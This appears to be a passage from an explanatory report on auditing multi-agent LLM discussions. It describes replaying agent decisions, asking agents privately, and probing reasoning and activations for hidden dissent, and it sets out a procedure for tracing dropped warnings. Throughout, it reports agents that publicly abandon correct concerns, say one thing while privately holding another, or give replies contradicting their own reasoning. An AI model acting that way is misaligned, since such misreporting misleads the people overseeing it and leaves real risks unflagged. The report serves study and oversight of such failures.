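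The choice of questions may matter even more. Hao and colleagues took 14,055 answers that GPT-4o had gotten right, including many to questions on which all its copies had agreed, and showed it three peers who gave the same wrong answer and one who gave the correct one. It abandoned only 5.05% of those answers. On questions that had divided its copies, agents with one supporter gave up their answers in 41.6% of cases. Agents had one supporter in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from how hard or ambiguous the questions were. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap that Qu and colleagues found, as they point out.

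Wynn and colleagues also found more harmful answer changes than beneficial ones, but they had no self-reflection control, so an unknown share of those changes had nothing to do with peers.

The two main results are compatible because an agent with support from some of its peers can gain from a discussion, while an agent that stands alone, as Agent 1 did, is at high risk of giving up a correct answer. But all of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and an agent might defend a warning about a deleted database column more firmly than an exam answer.

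### Why telling agents to resist their peers doesn't raise accuracy

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful conformity. They added an instruction to change an answer only for "a concrete reason", and first tested it on agents that had answered correctly and consistently when working alone. Among the 294 that a statistical model rated most likely to conform, the share that switched from correct to wrong fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. But every agent in this test had started with the correct answer, so any instruction that made agents change their answers less often would have looked useful.

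In real use, nobody knows in advance which agents are right. A second test therefore covered the fifth of all 5,200 pairs in which the agent seemed most likely to adopt any peer's answer. According to the June version, the instruction reduced adoption by 9.0 percentage points. Switches from wrong to correct answers fell by 2.1 points, and switches to wrong answers, including those by agents that were already wrong, fell by 6.9. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be chance. Only 19.4% of the answers in this group were correct at the start, so there were few correct answers to protect.

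Better prediction would not easily solve this. Hao and colleagues used features of the first round, such as the number of peers who shared an agent's answer, to predict whether the agent would adopt a peer's answer, with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.66 when they used the same features to predict harmful adoption alone.

Hu gives a logical reason for the difficulty. A change of answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes would have to determine whether the first answer was correct. In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the opposite answer after three peers chose it.

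Hu tested a filter based on the model's confidence. It blocked about 95% of harmful answer changes, but also most of the beneficial ones. Hu also altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with correct answers. This changed how often the model revised its answers, but harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together. An operator who tells agents to stand by their objections should therefore expect more false alarms to persist along with the true warnings.

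### Replaying a case from the transcript

An auditor can apply the self-reflection control after the fact by rerunning an agent from a saved point in the transcript with one thing changed. This is a replay. For the release review, it would work like this:

1. Find the point just before Agent 1 saw its peers' replies, and restore everything that it had in its context then, including its own warning.
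2. Generate its next message several times without the replies, using a neutral request to continue the review.
3. Generate the message the same number of times with the replies exactly as they appeared.
4. Shuffle the messages, and have a person who doesn't know which version produced each one mark whether Agent 1 keeps its warning.
5. Compare how often it drops the warning in the two versions.

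Suppose Agent 1 drops the warning in 3 of 20 runs (15%) without its peers and in 15 of 20 (75%) with them. The peers then raise the chance of a withdrawal by 60 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 points. Four runs of each kind would be too few, because a difference between one withdrawal and three could easily be due to chance.

The auditor can also estimate how likely it is that the peers caused the withdrawal in the original transcript. If *q* is the share of withdrawals without peers and *p* the share with them, the estimate is

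(*p* − *q*) / *p* = (0.75 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 80%.

This assumes that peers never make a withdrawal less likely in any individual run. That may not hold, because Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often when it saw its peers.

The third step is needed because the transcript's withdrawal with peers present comes from a single run, which the auditor picked because of that withdrawal. That run also came from the original system, which the restored version may not match perfectly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, a method that accounts for this mismatch by comparing each changed action with a "placebo", a rerun of the original action after the same restoration. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a study of AI players in a game of hidden identities. The researchers replayed game days from saved checkpoints with one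 player's speech rewritten, and ran each replay twice with no rewriting to measure how much the model varied on its own.

Removing the peers' replies also shortens the prompt, and the extra text may affect the answer regardless of what it says. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to check this by replaying a decision with the partner's real message, with no message, with unrelated filler, and with the same filler presented as a message from the partner. An auditor could add similar runs in which Agent 2, Agent 3 and Agent 4 write about something harmless.

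Hao and colleagues showed models a peer's wrong answer, either alone or with empty reasoning, such as the remark that the option "fits the overall context of the question". GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 13.4 points more often with the empty reasoning than without it, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 12.0 points less often. A detailed wrong argument swayed all three models in the test more than empty reasoning did.

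If the peers as a group swayed Agent 1, the auditor may want to know which of them did. Removing one reply at a time can give the wrong answer. If any one of the three replies was enough to sway Agent 1, the other two will still do so when one is removed, and each reply will seem to have had no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software for a related problem, in which several steps of an agent's run cause a failure together. The software estimates each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across many combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps had to go wrong together, it divided the responsibility almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on small artificial cases with known causes.

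### What an operator has to save

A log of the group chat is rarely enough to replay an agent's decision. Shah's software needs the agent's standing instructions, tool descriptions and full message history exactly as they were when it made the decision. Agents in the same group can have different instructions, and some systems shorten or summarise long histories before passing them on, so the operator should save what each agent received. The operator should also record the exact model version, the temperature and any random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run).

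The message history alone is not enough to replay an agent that uses tools. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services require snapshots of the environment, which nobody can rebuild from the messages. Suppose Agent 1 can search the billing code during the replay. If engineers have since removed the reference to tax_region to fix the failed billing run, the replayed agent will find no reference and withdraw its warning for a good reason. The auditor therefore needs the code as it stood on the evening of the review. Replays that can send emails, change records or spend money need simulated tools, and Shah leaves real tools with these side effects out of scope.

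### What a replay cannot show

If the provider has updated or withdrawn the model, a replay shows how its replacement behaves. The result may help the operator decide whether the current system is at risk, but it is weak evidence about what happened in the original review because models can differ widely. On the same test, one model changed 12% of its answers and another changed 74%.

Even an unchanged model may produce different output when replayed. According to Shah, hosted models vary at temperature zero because the provider processes many users' requests together, and small rounding differences can change the output. The software therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A model running alone on the auditor's own computer with a fixed seed replayed exactly. If Agent 1 almost never drops its warning in the replays with peers, the auditor can't tell whether the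 original withdrawal was rare or whether the restored version lacks something important.

A replay also becomes harder to interpret when it continues past the next message. If Agent 1 keeps its warning in the second round, the other agents will respond to it, and every later message may differ from the transcript. Rerunning an early, irrelevant step can then appear to change the outcome, because the agents also get a new chance at the decision that mattered. Shah addresses this by looking for the latest step at which a new attempt still changes the result. For the release, that could be the message in which Agent 1 withdrew its warning, or a later one in which another agent had a last chance to ask about billing.

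The auditor also can't use a replay to distinguish informational from normative influence, because either would make Agent 1 drop its warning more often when the replies were present. To separate the two, the auditor would have to change the replies, for example by giving Agent 1 the same test results in an automated report without any peer's approval.

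## Detecting concerns that agents hold but no longer state

A replay can show that Agent 1's peers made it more likely to approve the release, but not what Agent 1 would have said about billing if someone had asked it privately at that moment. It might still have said that the billing run would fail, or it might have said that the release was safe, since "I approve" is consistent with both answers.

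A public transcript can therefore miss cases where an agent keeps the right answer but stops defending it, or loses the right answer without saying so, for example by turning to the changelog. Researchers have looked for these cases in private answers, in the reasoning some models write before they reply, and in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### Asking each agent privately after every round

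In *Believed but Not Said*, ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were attackers instructed to argue for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent that was not an attacker the question, showing it the last five rounds of the chat. A second model labelled these private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain.

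The study covered six models and 143 questions. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private at the end. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

Most of this change did not appear in the chat. With three attackers, ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. In one discussion, an agent called Grace privately answered that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies (he was born in Amsterdam). In the chat, Grace only noted the discrepancy between the two cities and asked what explained it.

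Agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns and endorsed it in 2.3%. In most of the remaining turns, they hedged or didn't mention it. These turns are the closest to a dropped warning, but in the chat they look much like Grace's turns.

The timing of the private question could have inflated the gap, because an agent might have changed its mind after speaking, when it heard a later speaker. But 87.7% of the false private answers were already false before the round began. The question also told agents to use what the group had discussed, so they might have been summarising the discussion instead of giving their own answers. To check this, the researchers rebuilt the agents' inputs from saved logs and asked each agent for the answer it believed. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true one in 9.1% of cases. The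 new wording lowered the share of false final answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Google's Gemma-4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

The false answer also spread between ordinary agents. An agent that didn't yet hold it had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent had done so, and a 66% chance if at least five had. About 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by round 4, and agents rarely switched back. If an auditor interviews agents only at the end, many of those that began with the right answer will sincerely report the wrong one.

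A public concession was an early sign that an agent would privately adopt the false claim. Among agents that spoke first in a round and still held the true answer, 27.8% of those that publicly endorsed the false claim held it privately after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. The concession may not have caused the switch, since agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to concede.

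These agents faced attackers that repeated a falsehood for 16 rounds, which is much harsher pressure than three colleagues pointing to a test report. The labelling model may also have missed some implicit endorsements, which would overstate the gap between private and public answers.

### When agents disagree only in private

Other studies find the reverse pattern, in which agents agree in public and disagree in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two agents discuss decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. Before each public message, the agent gave an answer that the prompt called confidential. The public and confidential answers differed in about 3% of turns in the basic version, and in roughly 40% when the prompt gave one agent an incentive to agree with the other. Rates by model ranged from 9.3% for Claude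 Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports that agents that privately opposed a policy conformed in public at rates of 64% to 94%. But the prompts had assigned them that opposition and told them they wanted to fit in. When the prompts left out the desire to fit in and the suggestion that everybody else agreed, the rates were still 52% to 92%. The scoring counted neutral messages as conformity, so some of these agents had simply not objected to the policy.

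These results probably differ from those in *Believed but Not Said* because the agents faced a different kind of pressure. Ghaffarizadeh and YS gave agents a social reason to agree, which leaves the facts of the case unchanged. The attackers repeated factual claims to agents, which could change their answers even in private. Deutsch and Gerard draw a similar distinction between normative and informational influence. Neither set of experiments closely matches Agent 1's situation, because its peers repeated a fact that was true but irrelevant.

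### Estimating how often agents withhold dissent

The threshold that Mansuri and colleagues derived, described in the first section, depends on how often agents withhold dissent, how often they internalise the majority's answer (adopt it in private too), and how strongly reconsidering moves them towards the correct answer. To estimate these rates, the researchers recorded a public and a private answer from every agent in each round. An auditor with such a log would proceed as follows:

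1. Find every round in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority that it could see. Each of these is an opportunity to dissent.
2. Count how often the agent stated the majority's answer. This share estimates the withholding rate *c*.
3. Among those cases, count how often the agent's private answer in the same round also matched the majority. This share estimates the internalisation rate *a*.
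4. For agents that saw dissent, estimate how readily they changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, allowing for how much dissent each one saw. The difference is the net correction rate γ.

Suppose a log contains 200 opportunities to dissent. Agents state the majority's answer in 120 of them, and in 90 of those the private answer has moved as well. Then *c* = 120 / 200 = 0.6 and *a* = 90 / 120 = 0.75. If the two correction rates are 0.40 and 0.10, γ is 0.30, and the critical withholding rate is

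*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*) = 0.30 / 1.05 ≈ 0.29.

These agents withhold dissent about twice as often as the threshold allows, so the model predicts that a small correct minority will shrink.

Simple shares like these look more certain than they are, because several rounds about the same task tend to go the same way. Mansuri and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method, which calculates how plausible each possible rate is given the log. It allows every task ℓ its own withholding rate *c*ℓ:

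*c*ℓ ~ Beta(*c*φ, (1 − *c*)φ), *k*ℓ ~ Binomial(*n*ℓ, *c*ℓ).

Here *n*ℓ is the number of opportunities in the task and *k*ℓ the number in which the agent withheld dissent. The Beta distribution describes how the tasks' rates vary around the overall rate *c*, and a larger φ means they vary less. The researchers estimated *a* in the same way and γ with a related method, then calculated a range of plausible values for *c* − *c*\*. If the range includes zero, they treat the group as undecided.

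"Withholding" here also covers agents that changed their minds for a good reason, such as new evidence in the same round. In the invented log, this could apply to any of the 90 cases in which the agent's private answer also changed. An auditor looking for unstated concerns should start with the other 30, in which the agent stated the majority's answer but still privately disagreed. The auditor can find these cases without an answer key, but needs one to estimate γ.

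The main experiment used nine models in groups of five, acting as a hiring panel. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and the agents could identify the stronger one only by pooling their private notes. In each round, an agent could publish a recommendation and one note. Agents instructed to state their honest answer even if everyone disagreed withheld dissent less often and gained more from discussion, while those instructed to value cohesion withheld dissent more often. Hao and colleagues found no such gain from telling agents to resist their peers, but their instruction discouraged agents from changing their answers rather than encouraging them to state their disagreement.

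In a further test, replacing each agent's public answer with its private one raised the gain from discussion only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave matching answers in public and private, so there was little hidden disagreement.

Turning reasoning off (or down to the lowest setting, for Gemini) increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. Agents internalised the majority's answer less often or about as often as before, and their net correction rate rose, but how often they withheld dissent did not change consistently. With reasoning on, they also tended to publish notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the correct candidate. Asking agents privately for only their verdict would miss these withheld notes, because an agent can agree with the group and still hold a clue that nobody else has seen.

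Reasoning isn't always harmful. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority in 6.7% of cases when they reasoned before answering and 13.3% when they answered directly. On the hiring panel, most agents couldn't work out the right answer from their own notes, so careful reasoning could lead them to the wrong candidate. Switching reasoning off would also remove a record that an auditor might need.

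### Looking for the concern in written reasoning

If the operator stores a model's written reasoning, an auditor can check whether Agent 1 wrote something like "billing still reads this column" just before approving the release.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for such mismatches by having a user challenge a model's answer eight times without offering new evidence. They checked the reasoning behind the first reply in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B abandoned a correct answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning still reached the correct answer in about 50% of these cases. With reasoning switched off, the figure was 13% to 15%. In one example, the user asked only "Are you sure?" and the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C but replied with D.

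A second model agreed with 86 of 100 such labels, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed with one. Some of the reasoning was therefore ambiguous, so a mismatch does not always mean that the model clearly reached one answer and gave another. The main results also rest on only 67 and 40 abandoned answers from one model, and the pressure came from a single user. Agents in a group can show a similar mismatch. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, some agents' reasoning showed that they recognised a problem, but they still joined in.

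An auditor should flag a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its reply for review, but not correct the reply automatically. When Li, Krishnan and Padman regenerated replies to match the reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 percentage points on the two sets of questions. They attribute the drop to the reasoning produced under pressure, which also contained the user's wrong option.

Written reasoning influences what models say. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning, and an element that normally appeared in over 99% of responses became 73 to 92 percentage points less common. But the Qwen3-32B results show that a reply can contradict the reasoning before it. If the reasoning doesn't mention billing, the auditor can't conclude that the model had no information about the problem at that point.

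### Reading a model's activations

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent that has given in to its peers still represents the premise behind its original answer. They used statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The model has to get from the church to Spain, which the researchers call the bridge, and then from Spain to Madrid. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, so any sign of it in the model's activations could not simply have been copied from the conversation.

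The researchers read the activations at the point where the agent began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into a ranking of words that the model is close to producing. Their score is how often the bridge ranked among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary, minus the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means no difference. They fixed the main tests in advance and ran them on four open-weight models, then repeated them with the agent's first answer hidden from it:

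| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score, visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores cover only agents that gave in to three peers. When their first answer was visible, these agents still represented the bridge in three of the four models, but barely did in Llama. When that answer was hidden, they represented the bridge in all four.

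To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for the bridge in agents that had given in. In the example, this would mean pushing the activations towards "Spain" and checking whether the agent returned to "Madrid". In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely one in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when the push was towards an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touch. Pushing towards the bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although pushing directly towards the original answer worked in all four models. Ni and Zou did not plan these tests in advance and picked the strength that worked best, so even the Qwen results need repeating.

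Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. Even with its first answer hidden, an agent could work out the bridge from the question alone. A model that processes "Sagrada Familia" may compute "Spain" regardless of what it outputs next, much as a reader can understand an objection without agreeing with it. In Agent 1, a signal about the billing service might show only that the model had processed its own earlier message.

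A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator told agents which answer to give regardless of their own view, the bridge scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three models. Because these agents had been told what to answer, the low scores did not show that they had changed their minds.

The method also requires the auditor to know what to look for. Ni and Zou could search for a single place name, and only in facts that the model already knew, which made up 3% to 9% of the collection they used. Nobody has shown that the method can find a whole claim, such as a warning about a deleted column.

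### What each kind of evidence requires

| Evidence | What the operator needs | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers | A separate question to each agent in every round, or its exact input so that an auditor can ask later | Whether the agent answers differently apart from the group | The answer depends on the wording, and the agent may already have adopted the group's view |
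| Written reasoning | The full reasoning text, if the system exposes it | A concern that nobody thought to ask about | The reply may contradict it, and it may leave out what influenced the model |
| Activations | The model's weights and the agent's exact input | Whether the model represents a specific premise that nobody stated | Representing a premise is not believing it, and a low score proves little |

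Private answers and written reasoning are more practical than activations for most operators, because users of a hosted commercial model usually can't see its activations. Written reasoning is worth saving from every run, since it requires no extra calls and an auditor can search it for concerns that nobody anticipated. Private answers are better for counting how many agents hold a concern, because every agent answers the same question.

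In real work, though, it is hard to choose what to ask the agents. "Is there any reason not to release this tonight?" invites an agent to invent an objection, while "Does billing still read tax_region?" reveals the concern. An auditor could ask every agent the open question before and after the discussion, and also ask fresh copies that never saw the discussion. An objection that Agent 1 raises both times, but not in the chat, would be better evidence of an unstated concern than one it raises only when asked afterward.

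The results also depend on whether the public and private answers are requested together. Mansuri and colleagues asked for the private answer in a separate call because a model that has just committed to a public answer tends to keep its private one consistent with it. When they asked for both in one reply, some cases moved from internalisation to withholding, so the same group appeared to have more hidden dissent.

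### Whether asking privately changes the discussion

Asking an agent about its concerns in private can leave the discussion unaffected, because a language model carries nothing over from a separate call unless the system saves it. A person may find a concern harder to drop after telling an interviewer about it. *Believed but Not Said* and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues both kept private answers out of the text that agents saw later. If an agent has a persistent notebook or shared files, its private answers would need to be kept out of those too, or it might read them in the next round.

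Showing the private answer to the agent could change what happens next. Ni and Zou did not test this directly, but Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise made far fewer errors after writing down their own judgment. Llama, however, gave in more often when its answer was visible.

Showing agents each other's private answers is a stronger intervention. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had groups of four agents decide whether to proceed, block or seek further review in 480 scenarios, including workplace safety and financial compliance. The agents first decided alone, then saw comments that hinted at support for a wrong decision. Accuracy fell in all nine models, from 77.6% to 61.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.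 The researchers then showed each agent what the others had decided alone. Depending on the model, 62% to 100% of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision returned to it.

Most of the private decisions were correct, so agents may have recovered by following a better majority. Agent 1 would have had no such majority to follow if the other four also favoured the release in private. In the study by YS, one open objection was also often not enough to raise opposition sharply. When a participant publicly opposed the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models. An operator who finds a lone private objection to a release should therefore send it to a person rather than rely on the group to reconsider.

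## Tracing a warning through a free-text transcript

Many operators store only the messages agents send each other, so an auditor can't check private answers or activations. Ordinary messages also contain no answer letter that a program could compare between rounds. To trace Agent 1's warning through the release review, someone has to decide which sentences raise a concern, which later messages refer to it, and whether any of them answer it.

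In the 2026 version of *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues did something close to this for teams of AI agents that answer medical questions. An AI auditor read the teams' discussions at fixed points and checked them for ten kinds of failure, including cases where a team discarded a correct minority view. Combining their checks with labelling methods from other studies would provide most of a procedure for tracing warnings, but nobody has tested the combination.

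### A procedure in six steps

1. Extract the concerns. The input is the whole transcript, with its turns numbered. The output is one record per concern, which states who raised it, what it claims, what evidence it gives, how serious the consequences would be, and in which turn it appears. Zhu and colleagues used a similar format when they had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, list failures in 720 discussions: each entry had a label, a reason and a quoted passage. They were not looking for concerns, so this step is an adaptation.

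2. Link later mentions. The input is one record and every turn after it. The output is a list of the turns that refer to the concern, with the speaker's stance in each. The stance labels come from *Believed but Not Said*, whose researchers knew in advance which claim to follow. An auditor of real work has only the wording from step 1.

3. Record the replies. The input is the record and all the turns in which another agent could have responded. The output states, for each turn, whether it addresses the claim and whether it adds evidence. Two checks in the medical audit work this way. One asks whether a message adds anything to the discussion so far, and the other asks whether it acknowledges a contradiction between earlier claims.

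4. Assign an ending. The input is the list of mentions and replies. The output is one of four endings (answered, overruled with reasons, withdrawn with no new evidence, never mentioned again), or a note that the agent objected to the end or had no later turn. The medical audit doesn't use these endings, but it has a similar rule for a lead agent that changes its diagnosis, which passes only if the agent gives a specific reason.

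5. Judge whether the concern was correct. The input is the claim and the code, data or documents it refers to. The output is "correct", "incorrect" or "undecided", with the evidence. The medical audit likewise counts an overridden minority view as a failure only if the view was right.

6. Flag the case. The input is every record whose concern ended without an answer. The output is a short report for a person, with the passages that show what happened. The medical auditor returned a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation. Quoted passages are more useful, because a reviewer can check them against the transcript.

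For the release review, with Agent 1's warning as turn 1 and its approval as turn 6, the procedure would produce this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern | The release deletes tax_region, which billing still reads |
| Author and turn | Agent 1, turn 1 |
| Evidence given | The billing service reads the column, and the tests don't cover billing |
| Severity | High: the next billing run could fail |
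| Later mentions | None by name; turn 6 gives approval ("Agreed, the tests pass. I approve.") |
| Replies | Turns 2 to 4 repeat the test result; turn 5 is about the changelog |
| New evidence | None: every agent had read the test report before turn 1 |
| Ending | Withdrawn with no new evidence |
| Correct? | Yes: the billing code reads tax_region |
| Passages for the reviewer | Turns 1 to 4, turn 6 and the line of billing code |

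The auditor would record Agent 5's request for a clearer changelog separately, with low severity. If Agent 5 had no later turn, the auditor could not conclude that the agent had dropped the request.

### Where the steps go wrong

Auditors can miss warnings because agents often phrase them softly. If Agent 1 had asked "Has anyone looked at billing?", an auditor that searched only for claims would have missed the warning, while one that recorded every question would have collected many trivial ones. Even the original message requires some interpretation, since Agent 1 never wrote that the billing run would fail or that the team should wait. The auditor should therefore rate severity by what would happen if the concern were true, rather than by how strongly the agent worded it.

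An agent may also spread one concern over several turns. Suppose Agent 1 mentions in turn 1 that the release deletes tax_region, in turn 4 that no test covers billing, and in turn 7 that billing reads the column. Each message states a neutral fact, so an auditor that reads one turn at a time finds no warning. Zhu and colleagues gave their auditor the accumulated discussion for checks that depend on earlier messages, and extraction requires the same context. In step 2, the auditor can make the opposite mistake and link unrelated messages. If it links everything that mentions "billing", it may merge Agent 1's warning with a complaint about a typo in the invoice template, and a reply that fixes the typo will appear to answer both.

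Polite agreement is often misread in step 4. "Good point about the tests, and I'm happy to approve once someone has checked billing" sounds at first like a withdrawal, but the concern still stands. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tested AI models on a related judgement by comparing their labels with human labels on 40 rounds of negotiation between agents. People found that agents had recovered from a misunderstanding in 15% of the rounds, but Gemini 3.1 Pro found this in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40%. The study explains that a labeller has to see both a correction and a sign that the other agent took it up. An AI auditor that makes the same mistake with warnings would mark too many of them as answered.

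The models' results also depended on the set-up. People labelled 42.5% of the rounds as "coordination withdrawal". Gemini labelled 20% that way using general instructions, and Opus labelled 47.5% using specialised ones. Opus agreed with the people much more closely, but both the model and the instructions had changed, so either could explain the improvement.

Even a detailed summary can hide a disagreement. In one medical case about which lymph nodes count as distant in oesophageal cancer, three specialist agents used incompatible staging rules to reach the same wrong answer, and the lead agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. An auditor with the full transcript can test for this by checking whether every open concern appears in the summary.

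### Ways to judge whether a concern was correct

If there is no answer key, an operator can create the equivalent by planting a known fault, such as a deleted column, in a practice release. This test shows how the agents handle that kind of fault, but not how often their warnings about real releases are correct.

A later outcome is more realistic but easier to misread. The billing run might have failed because of an expired password, so the auditor needs an error message that names tax_region. A night without a failure doesn't prove the warning was wrong, since billing may read the column only at the end of the month.

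A more direct method is to test the warning. An engineer can delete the column from a copy of the database and run billing against the copy, even if the team cancelled the real release. Replaying the agents instead tests what made Agent 1 withdraw the warning. Testing the warning directly works well for software faults but badly for a claim that a contract clause won't hold in court. For claims like that, the operator has to ask an expert, and experts may disagree.

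Knowing the outcome can also distort the rest of the audit. Once a labeller knows that billing failed, Agent 1's message looks like an obvious alarm and the three replies look careless. The labeller might have skipped the same message in a release that went well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a way to limit this effect. An AI labeller looked for errors in 500 discussions that had reached a correct answer, without being told the outcomes, and the researchers compared the results with those from failed discussions.

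An audit for dropped warnings can do the same by having one person complete steps 1 to 4 before learning what happened, and another person judge correctness. The medical audit's instructions told the human experts to read the correct answer before reading the discussion. They needed the answer to decide whether a minority had been right, but not to decide whether an agent had ignored a contradiction, so hindsight may have influenced some of those labels. The instructions did remind them that a flawed discussion can still end in a correct answer.

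Including successful discussions also keeps an auditor from blaming a failure on behavior that is common in successes too. In the medical audit, agents repeated their initial views without adding anything in 98.42% of cases. These included nearly all the successes, but an auditor who read only the failures might conclude that the repetition had caused them.

### Checking that labels mean the same thing to different people

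A count of dropped warnings is only as good as the agreement on what "dropped" means. To measure this, at least two people label the same transcripts independently. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two people each read the same 100 concerns and each mark 10 as dropped. They agree on 6 dropped concerns and on 86 others, which is 92% agreement. But two people who each picked 10% of the concerns at random would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

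κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more labellers.

Labelers often disagree at first about how to classify agents' failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), the initial kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and different readings of fine-grained categories. A person and an AI model agreed more on the names of failures, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 on two sets of material. The researchers treat those figures only as supporting evidence, and they had a second person label 280 items without seeing the earlier labels. This is a sensible precaution because a person and a model could share a misreading that another person would notice.

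People may find it easier to agree on where something went wrong than on what to call it. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 cases. All three picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases, but the same set of categories in only 52%. Agreement was lowest for the category covering repeated or stalled progress (kappa 0.37), and the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. An audit of warnings probably needs a similar rule to separate "overruled with reasons" from "withdrawn with no new evidence". One candidate is the test from the release review, which is whether the reply, if true, would make the concern false or outweigh it.

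Labellers then have to settle their disagreements. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) both describe panels of three experts who discussed uncertain labels until they agreed. The experts in the 2025 study wanted everyone to be persuaded, so they did not just follow the majority. Still, a panel that talks until everyone agrees can produce the same conformity the audit is supposed to detect. An operator should therefore keep each person's first label and calculate kappa from those, as *Repair or Resample?* did.

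The agreed labels can then be used to test an AI auditor. The test needs held-out transcripts, which nobody used to write the definitions or the auditor's instructions. Precision is the share of the auditor's flags that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If an auditor flags 10 concerns, 7 of them real, and misses 3 other real ones, its precision and recall are both 70%. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search the transcripts that the auditor did not flag.

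### The audit of medical AI teams

Zhu and colleagues examined six published designs for teams of medical agents. In five of them, a lead agent combines the other agents' opinions into one answer, while the sixth, ReConcile, takes a vote weighted by the agents' confidence. Each team answered 100 questions from each of six test sets:

- MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
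- PubMedQA asks about the findings of research abstracts.
- MedXpertQA has harder clinical questions that take several steps of reasoning.
- PathVQA asks about pathology images.
- VQA-RAD and SLAKE ask about X-rays and other scans.

The researchers repeated this with four models for each test set, including GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for 14,400 cases in total. Teamwork had mixed effects on accuracy. A small Qwen model scored 77% on SLAKE alone and 87% in one team, while GPT-5.2 scored 77% on PubMedQA alone and 67% to 72% in teams.

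GPT-5.2 was given the correct answers and proposed failure labels for the 720 discussions, which two clinical experts then condensed into ten categories. Two experts independently labelled a further 360 discussions (the table of their scores lists 330) and found no failure outside the ten. Their average kappa was 0.76. Gemini 3 Flash was the auditor for the main study.

To test the auditor, the researchers drew 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each category. Three clinicians judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as the truth.

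| Failure | What the auditor looks for | Share of audited cases | Flags that clinicians upheld, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | Findings that contradict the case or image | 16.63% | 13 |
| Modality neglect | An answer that ignores the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| Role-task mismatch | A specialist who doesn't fit the case | 22.71% | 19 |
| Unused specialist knowledge | A specialist who gives only general remarks | 42.73% | 12 |
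| Repetition of initial views | A message that adds nothing new | 98.42% | 17 |
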